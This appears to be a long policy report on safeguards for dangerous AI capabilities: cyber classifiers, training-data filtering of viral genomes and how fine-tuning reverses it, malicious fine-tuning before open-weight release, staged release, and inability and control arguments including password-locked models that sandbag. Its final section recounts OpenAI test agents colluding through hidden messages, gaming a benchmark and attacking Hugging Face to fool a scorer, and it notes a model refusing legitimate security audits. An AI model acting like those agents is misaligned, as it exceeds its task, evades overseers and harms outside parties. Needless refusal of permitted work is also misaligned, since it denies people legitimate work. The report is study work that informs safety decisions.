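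Leaving out that training may have limited Opus 5's ability to develop exploits, which would make the omission a mild form of removal. But Mythos is also the stronger model overall, which could explain the gap between them. Either way, the omission did not stop Opus 5 from becoming good at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic therefore controls how people use the skill. It gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that everyone can use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The safeguards still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Anthropic explains that people more commonly use searches of binaries for attacks.

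This rule separates two uses of much the same ability. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, while someone probing another company's product often has only the compiled version. A classifier can detect which one a request contains, so the kind of file is rough evidence about the user.

Having a program's source code is very rough evidence that someone is defending it. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source project, including people who want to attack its users, and defenders often have to examine compiled files because malware usually arrives in that form. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, says that everyone can use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. Security professionals who need to do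 this work can apply for one of three tiers of access.

A training-data filter can't give a model the ability to find a flaw in source code while withholding what it needs to find a similar flaw in a binary, and it can't make an exception for a vetted company. Suppression can do both, and the developer can change the restrictions later. If the weights are open, however, anyone can remove the restrictions, so neither approach works well for cyber capabilities, and the developer has to look mainly at marginal risk.

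### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The best-known attempt at removal in a released biological model involved Evo 2, which learned from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training the model on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Evo 2 can predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes people, animals and plants) from the training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

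According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), the exclusion made the model worse at predicting human viruses, and when testers tried to make it write proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". But people have downloaded the open weights more than 100,000 times, and biologists routinely fine-tune such models. Arc's own scientists fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of bacteriophage genomes, and 16 of the 285 new phages they designed and tested worked in the laboratory. This result doesn't show that fine-tuning would work as well for viruses left out of the original training data. Arc Institute also reports that outside researchers found Evo 2 could learn from examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning may not be the only way to supply the missing information.

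Two studies in 2025 tested how far the exclusion held. Both used a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters, and both measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a sequence. For a sequence of $N$ letters,

$$\mathrm{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each letter after seeing those before it. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each an equal chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect one has a perplexity of 1.

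Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful viruses that infect people and, as a control, another on bacteriophages. The first copy's median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the genomes used for fine-tuning, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 viral genomes it hadn't seen. The control reached 3.73 on those 12, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement on the fine-tuning genomes was therefore probably memorisation, though 12 genomes are too few to rule out a modest general gain.

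Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a mutation with this effect above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.59. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8. At least on this task, someone would gain more from using EVEscape than from undoing the exclusion.

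Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how closely related the fine-tuning data must be to a species for a model to learn to predict its DNA. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species, and tested it on the one left out. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single processor, the model predicted that species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. It did much worse when they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of the family. In one family, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another, it did not fall significantly even after much longer training.

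A developer who excludes one dangerous species from the training data but keeps its close relatives achieves little. Excluding the whole family gives more protection, but only until someone obtains sequences from that family.

Wei and colleagues then measured how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses. About 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That would cost about $116 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The new score was close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included such viruses. But ESM-2 is itself relatively poor at this task, as Maiwald and colleagues point out.

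The fine-tuning may not have been necessary. Wei and colleagues trained simple readouts on the internal activity of the original Evo 2 and got a correlation of 0.159. A similar readout, trained on only 37 examples, predicted how deadly influenza strains were to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46. They conclude that the model probably picked up relevant knowledge despite the filter. But the same method applied to Llama, a language model with no training on genetic sequences, implies a correlation of about 0.26 on the influenza task. Some of Evo 2's score must therefore come from what the readout learned from its examples, or from simple patterns that any large network would pick up.

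Wei and colleagues describe the recovered abilities as modest and not readily exploitable. Neither study tested whether a fine-tuned Evo 2 could write working viral sequences, the ability its developers most wanted to prevent. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have lowered the model's scores.

A more basic problem with both studies is that nobody has trained an Evo 2 with the viruses included. If a fine-tuned model does poorly, the exclusion may still be limiting it, or it might have done no better even if it had been trained on them. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training unfiltered protein models for comparison. After fine-tuning restored the viral capability of their largest filtered model, they gave it and its unfiltered counterpart the same further training on laboratory data. The two scored within 0.001 of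 each other on new viral tests, so the recovered capability was as useful as if the model had been trained on the viral data from the start.

This makes the second explanation more likely for Evo 2 as well. If it is correct, the modest results in the 2025 studies are reassuring about the model's present abilities but not about excluding the data as a safeguard, and they will be less reassuring when better models appear. The results also count against relying on a filter's breadth. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering lasts longer when it covers a whole scientific field instead of a niche topic, but cheap fine-tuning by Maiwald and colleagues reversed even a filter that had removed every viral protein and its close relatives.

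The remaining obstacle is expertise, because an attacker has to choose suitable sequences, prepare them and run the training without damaging the model. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* accordingly describes data exclusion as slowing or deterring attackers, not blocking them. It also warns that language models can now help people undo the safeguards on open biological models. A hosted chatbot that refuses to discuss viruses might still help with what looks like a routine machine-learning job, so one model's protection may come to depend on another's safeguards.

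### What legitimate users lose

Studies of filtering usually report that it does little harm, because the model does as well as before on everything outside the filtered subject. In the largest protein model, filtering lowered the average correlation on 31 viral tests by 0.124. Researchers count that drop as a success, but it would make the model less useful to a virologist who wants to predict how a virus will mutate.

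Black and colleagues warn that weaker models of viruses could hinder vaccine design, particularly the choice of antigens (the parts of a virus that a vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise). This would matter most in an epidemic, when people need a vaccine quickly. None of these studies measured how much later a vaccine would arrive or how many useful designs researchers would miss. They measured prediction scores, which are an equally indirect guide to medical benefit and to danger.

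A narrower filter can do less harm to legitimate research. Maiwald and colleagues compared two filters on a protein model with 650 million parameters. Removing all viruses and their close relatives excluded 42 times as many entries as removing only the viruses that infect people, but the model's loss of ability on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. Much of the extra data would have helped people who study crop diseases or use bacteriophages to treat infections, and who present little danger.

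Some virologists have responded by building their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces the LucaVirus model, says that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of general biological models in virology. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained on data that include human pathogens. It argues that they are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and don't write whole new ones. That distinction is reasonable, but attackers can still use specialised models for prediction, so leaving viruses out of a general model does less to keep predictive tools from them.

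Suppression also hinders defenders. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collects complaints about Fable 5 from cryptocurrency developers, including one whose requests for a security audit the model refused outright. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, but Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards blocked some tasks unlikely to be dangerous. An AI company can correct such mistakes quickly. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often with Opus 5 than with Fable 5.

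Anthropic also aims to decide on defenders' applications for looser safeguards within seven business days. But individuals can get only the defensive tier, and the US government helps review applicants for the highest tier. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software. If Anthropic had removed the capability, it could not have offered it to defenders.

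Legitimate users of an open-weight model can restore a subject that was filtered out, at about the same cost as an attacker. A filter that costs $80 to reverse barely hinders a vaccine laboratory, which already has the sequences and probably knows someone who can do the training. It is a larger obstacle to a novice working alone. Filtering therefore favours some legitimate users, but only because of their expertise, and a hostile laboratory with the same expertise benefits equally.

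## Deciding whether to release weights

A company can't take back a model's weights once it publishes them, so it has to estimate beforehand how dangerous an altered copy would be, and how much that would add to the danger from models people can already download.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, recent reports on other open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that these refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker would alter. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss with malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible before releasing it.

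The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and this didn't make it worse at difficult science questions. They then trained it separately in biology and cybersecurity.

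For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with planted errors. One of their tests asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model did better than the experts. A developer who had tested only the released model could have taken the zero as evidence of safety. A malicious fine-tuning test doesn't count refusals as evidence of safety, because it removes them before measuring anything.

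The fine-tuned gpt-oss model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI also compared it with a version of o3, its hosted model, that answers every request. The fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on three of the four internal biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It usually beat the other open models, though often by a small margin. OpenAI hadn't given those models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

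In cybersecurity, extra training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions helped the model very little. Its score on harder puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, which more hacking practice doesn't fix.

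OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before releasing gpt-oss. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach what OpenAI classifies as High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

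The first answer relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. If the fine-tuned model is weaker than o3, it should also be below High. This is reasonable evidence if o3's rating was right and the researchers trained gpt-oss about as well as an attacker could. They acknowledge that they used small datasets and simple tools. Someone who downloads gpt-oss today can use better tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

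### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data. It reused a hazardous-text filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the cut. They removed the refusals from both models, which then did about equally well on biology.

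That result is discouraging for a developer hoping for an easy gain, but it comes from only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. It also provides little evidence about thorough filtering. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, removing half of them leaves five hundred from which a model can learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document.

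OpenAI suggests that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. OpenAI didn't test this, and it lists restoring the filtered documents among the methods that might make the model more dangerous. So its test may overstate how well filtering works. In protein models, restoring the missing data was cheap and effective, and an attacker with a million dollars could afford to try it. A developer that relies on removal should include this attack in its test.

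### Inkling and release in stages

In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a decision much like OpenAI's. The company tested Inkling itself, ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users.

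The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It considered equal test scores insufficient to show this, so it also asked whether Inkling would make a harmful capability easier to use, for instance because the model is easy to customise or can work with images and audio. OpenAI had noted a similar gap in its own study, which compared models only by their scores.

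Inkling was not among the most capable models, which made the decision easier. For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A small group would first use the model through an API, then the public would get monitored access, and the company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. Meanwhile, vetted defenders could find and patch weaknesses, and safety researchers could study the weights under controlled conditions.

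Customers could also fine-tune the model through a hosted service, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, while the company keeps the weights. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but it can monitor customers and cut them off. Many businesses want open weights so they can adapt a model to their work, and hosted fine-tuning gives them much of that benefit. It doesn't help people who need to keep their data on their own machines or who fear that the provider will withdraw the model.

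Evidence from the hosted stages is biased, because people who know that a company is watching may behave well or wait for the weights. A trial period with little misuse therefore doesn't establish that misuse will stay rare after the weights are released. The early stages are probably more useful for giving defenders a head start than for predicting what attackers will do. Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready for it.

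Others have proposed similar schemes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release because developers often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when they don't know how to achieve it safely. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, which might eventually include releasing some weights only to verified recipients. Limiting access this way would be hard to enforce. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week.

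Thinking Machines is also interested in separating dangerous capabilities from general ability, through filtering or later training. It calls this an open research question and doesn't rely on it in its case for Inkling.

### How small steps add up

For a single release, it makes sense to compare the model with others already available. If people can download an equally dangerous model today, withholding a second one protects nobody, because attackers will use the first. It also deprives researchers and businesses of whatever the second model does better.

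The trouble comes when every developer reasons this way. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores at most three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability, and that serious danger begins 15 points above today's best. Five releases in a row can each pass and together reach the dangerous level. If the best open score is now $c_0$ and each release may add up to $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ releases the best score can be as high as

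$$c_n = c_0 + n\varepsilon$$

The rule limits the size of each step, $\varepsilon$, but not the number of steps, $n$. Some steps may be too small to detect, since the margins of error in OpenAI's tests were several points wide. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this problem and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk.

OpenAI's first question does that by setting a ceiling at its High level. But the ceiling works only while developers are willing to stop there. Once one publishes a model above it, the next can truthfully say that its release adds nothing.

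Developers can also argue that someone else would soon publish an equivalent model. On that argument a release does extra harm only until the other model appears:

$$\text{added harm} = (h_{\text{with}} - h_{\text{without}}) \times m$$

Here $h_{\text{with}}$ and $h_{\text{without}}$ are the expected harm per month with and without the release, and $m$ is the number of months the release brings the capability forward. If $m$ is one, the added harm looks small. But if twelve successive releases each bring the next level of capability forward by a month, the capability arrives a year early, though no developer has counted more than one month.

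One model release can directly speed up another. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from China. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with the models available at its release would not have counted its later contribution to Inkling.

The baseline is also rising quickly. Reflection AI compared Beam with open models that included GLM-5.2, Inkling, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, all from the summer of 2026. Its "Limited" rating therefore means that Beam adds little to models that were only a few months old. A comparison with the open models of August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, might well have given a different answer. A developer could report one comparison with current models and another with models from a fixed date, so that readers can see how far the total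 has risen.

Two equally capable models can pose different risks if one is cheaper to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares costs on hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, could both solve every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

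### The open-weight lag

The time a closed developer gains by keeping its weights private depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, cites an analysis in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the lag at four months. Government testers found similar figures for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and for V4-Pro.

| Tester | What it tested | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
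|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

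AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025. But V4-Pro's lag was longer than seven months in the simulated network attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking. AISI regards the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

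AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Less than a year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated network attack unaided, though the exercises were different and OpenAI counted only complete successes. AISI's simulations had no defenders responding to the attack, so they don't show what GLM-5.2 could do against a well-protected company.

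A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. When CAISI tested models on developing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. AISI cautioned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would match that jump. Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 built almost as many working browser exploits as Mythos Preview, which suggests that at least one open model soon came close.

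The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws. Four months may be enough for a company that installs updates promptly, but not for a hospital with old equipment that is hard to update.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Stronger safeguards will do little to stop anyone who alters the published copy, so the delay helped mainly if those partners used it to find and repair vulnerable software, and two weeks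 is very little time for that.

### Testing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set.

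CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Whether it refuses seems to depend partly on how malicious a request sounds. An attacker can leave out the malicious purpose, so SaferAI's finding of no refusals is a better guide to how the model would respond to a careful attacker.

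For the release decision, the capability results matter more than either set of refusals. Beam's report prominently states that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful to a business that wants to build a product on Beam, but it would not matter in a malicious fine-tuning test.

According to CBS News, Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that claim holds up more generally, Kimi K3 raised the baseline for later releases considerably. AISI planned to run its cyber tests on the model after Moonshot published the weights. AISI can use the results to warn defenders and inform later release decisions, but they come too late to affect the decision to release Kimi K3's weights.

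An earlier model also shows how little reporting a problem to the developer can achieve. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week jailbreaking Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce material on weapons and attacks. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News published its story. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could have protected only its own service, not copies of the model run by others.

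### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter concedes that open models carry "real and distinct risks". It argues that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities.

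Hugging Face's experience is a strong example for the signatories, because it had to investigate an intrusion into its systems with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after hosted models blocked the work. Vetted access to a hosted model is the alternative, but small companies and volunteers who maintain free software are the least likely to have enrolled in time. Open weights also help researchers. Thinking Machines points out that much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusal training comes from studying open weights.

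Amodei replied a few days later. Anthropic hadn't signed the letter, and he rejected its claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. According to CBS News, he thought the opposite was "at least as likely". The history of abliteration supports him, since the research that explained how refusal works inside open models also gave everyone an easy way to remove it. The classifiers that have held up best against expert attackers also came from a company that keeps its weights private.

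Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Still, their claims conflict less than the argument suggests. Open weights can help researchers find weaknesses in a safeguard, and can help defenders who can't get hosted access, but they also make it much harder to protect anyone from those weaknesses. Whether the benefits outweigh that harm depends on the capability. A model that finds software flaws is directly useful to the people who fix them, whereas few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous.

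SaferAI wants developers to remove hazardous capabilities before they publish a model. This position is attractive because developers could keep publishing useful models that lack only a narrow part of biology or chemistry, and some protection would remain even after someone removed the models' refusals.

The filtering experiments support asking for SaferAI's remedy in biology but not relying on it. Many of the concerns about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are about hacking, which overlaps too much with ordinary programming for the remedy to address them.

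In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues imagine that a major attack has already happened and study which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed. Looking beyond the developer suits open weights well, because a dangerous copy usually passes from the developer to someone who alters it and then to a platform that distributes it.

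The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack will happen. These are useful because both sides of the dispute can explain almost any event afterwards. But the first attack would be a terrible way to test the predictions if it killed a great many people.

Some people would put society's defences ahead of safeguards in models. They can argue that, with open models only months behind, one company's restraint gives society little time to prepare, and that this time is valuable only if people use it. Fixing a security flaw also protects against every attacker, whatever model they use and wherever its developer is based. AISI accordingly points to British government advice that organisations should strengthen their basic security and use AI to defend themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which expected that even small open models might eventually reach its High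 level, also called for investment in society's resilience.

This argument is most convincing for software, where an update can reach millions of machines in a day. Biological defences take far longer. A new vaccine must be tested and manufactured, and better ventilation has to be installed building by building. If open models keep trailing by a few months, they will have the capability long before those defences are finished. Developers who put society's defences first would therefore have a reason to publish coding models fairly freely and to hold back models with dangerous biological abilities for much longer than two weeks.

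## Capabilities that a misaligned model could use itself

Most of the safeguards described so far are meant for cases where a person wants to cause harm and needs the model's help. But companies now also run models as agents, which write code, run programs and search the web during long tasks with little supervision. An agent can use a dangerous capability without anyone asking it to. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, whether it is secretly trying to gain power or only cheating on a test.

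Refusal training governs how a model answers a harmful request. A misaligned agent may receive an ordinary request, such as fixing a program, and break into a server while carrying it out. It could still recognise the break-in as harmful and stop, but that depends on the model's cooperation, which is in doubt if the model may be misaligned.

### Which safeguards still work

Account checks do nothing against this threat. A hospital that passes every identity check may still be running an agent that misbehaves. The checks can even slightly increase the risk, because vetted customers and their agents get looser safeguards.

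Classifiers do better, although developers built them mainly to screen people. A classifier can block working attack code whether the attack was the user's idea or the model's. It will be less reliable against an agent that has permission to attack one server and attacks another, since the code may look the same in both cases. A capable agent might also learn what triggers the classifier and avoid it.

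Data filtering works whatever the model's aims are, because a model can't use knowledge it never had. A human attacker can add that knowledge by fine-tuning, but a misaligned model can't fine-tune itself without access to its own weights and the computers needed to train them. But an agent with a web browser can read the papers that were filtered out, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models make good use of information given in the prompt.

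Limits on tools and network access are the most direct safeguard. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack anyone on it. But the limits fail if the agent finds a gap in them, and they make the agent less useful. For instance, a programming agent that can't download software libraries can't do many programming tasks.

### What an inability argument has to show

*Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper by Clymer and others, compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail, or doesn't steal. These correspond to arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness. A fourth argument, deference, relies on a credible AI adviser vouching for the system's safety. When the model itself is the threat, filtering supports an inability argument, classifiers and network limits support a control argument, and refusal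 training supports only a trustworthiness argument.

In an inability argument, a developer claims that its system couldn't cause unacceptable harm even with every restriction removed. To support this claim, a red team first lists ways in which users or the model could cause a disaster. It then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could do. For a plan in which the model earns money and copies itself across the internet, one proxy task is to open an account on an online job marketplace without help. The developer trains the model to do the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails.

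The developer also has to argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model won't acquire the ability after release, and that the red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans to compete with the users and the model. Since the red team will inevitably miss some plans, *Safety Cases* recommends a margin of safety, in which the model also fails at much easier versions of the tasks.

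Fine-tuning helps test for a capability because a misaligned model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Prompting alone works only if the model tries. Fine-tuning pushes the weights towards the right answers even if the model would have chosen not to give them. If a little fine-tuning produces good performance, the model probably had the ability already. Poor performance after a lot of fine-tuning is evidence that the model lacks it.

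Jain and colleagues used the same measure of removal in their story experiment, but tamper-resistance training could make it misleading. Methods such as TAR are meant to make fine-tuning fail even if some of the knowledge remains in the weights. A developer who applies one and then reports that fine-tuning recovered no knowledge may have tested only the defence. The developer should run the test on the model as it was before the defence was applied.

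### Password-locked models

To find out whether fine-tuning really does uncover hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built some. They trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The training data was

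$$D_{\mathrm{lock}}=\{(x,\,y): y\sim\pi^{\mathrm{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\mathrm{pwd}+x+\mathrm{pwd},\,y): y\sim\pi^{\mathrm{strong}}(x)\}$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ an answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{strong}}$ are the weak and strong models that supplied the answers. In the programming version, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code as badly as one with a billion unless it saw the password.

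The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability that was already there. Unlocking performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

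The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model overtook that model but never reached its own full ability, however many answers they supplied. If they could at least recognise good answers, they could often recover most of the remaining ability by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. But reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model produces, so *Safety Cases* treats failing to elicit an ability this way as weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

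The test is least reliable for the models that worry people most. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, nobody can write good training examples for it. *Safety Cases* also raises the possibility that a sufficiently advanced model could deliberately resist fine-tuning to keep an ability hidden. These experiments can't rule that out, because the locked models did nothing to resist retraining.

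### Inability and the newest models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, predicted that early safety cases would rely on a model's inability to do harm and that later ones mostly could not. For hacking, safety cases seem to have reached that later stage. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that experts had hardened and that had no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the models had to take administrative control of the network's research section on their own.

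According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The network had no security staff to respond to the attack, and an error in its setup gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But an inability argument has to show that a model is far from dangerous, and that would be hard to show for these models.

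A control argument also works only if the model's ability stays below some level. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that such an argument treats the red team's best attack as the limit of what the model could do. That assumption becomes hard to justify once the model is about as capable as the experts on the red team.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of how they behaved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

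OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that the flaw can't be used that way in 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

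They soon worked out the secret answers to their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, so they set out to learn how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find information about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

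The agents' written reasoning leaves little doubt that they knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access). METR found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

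Refusal training did not prevent the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built either model to answer every request. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers for the test, and METR thinks those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI had also had a warning in late June, when agents gained administrator access to the same download system and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the system. Within a day of the restart, agents were communicating again, using only the permissions they needed to install software. By July 13 they had regained administrator access.

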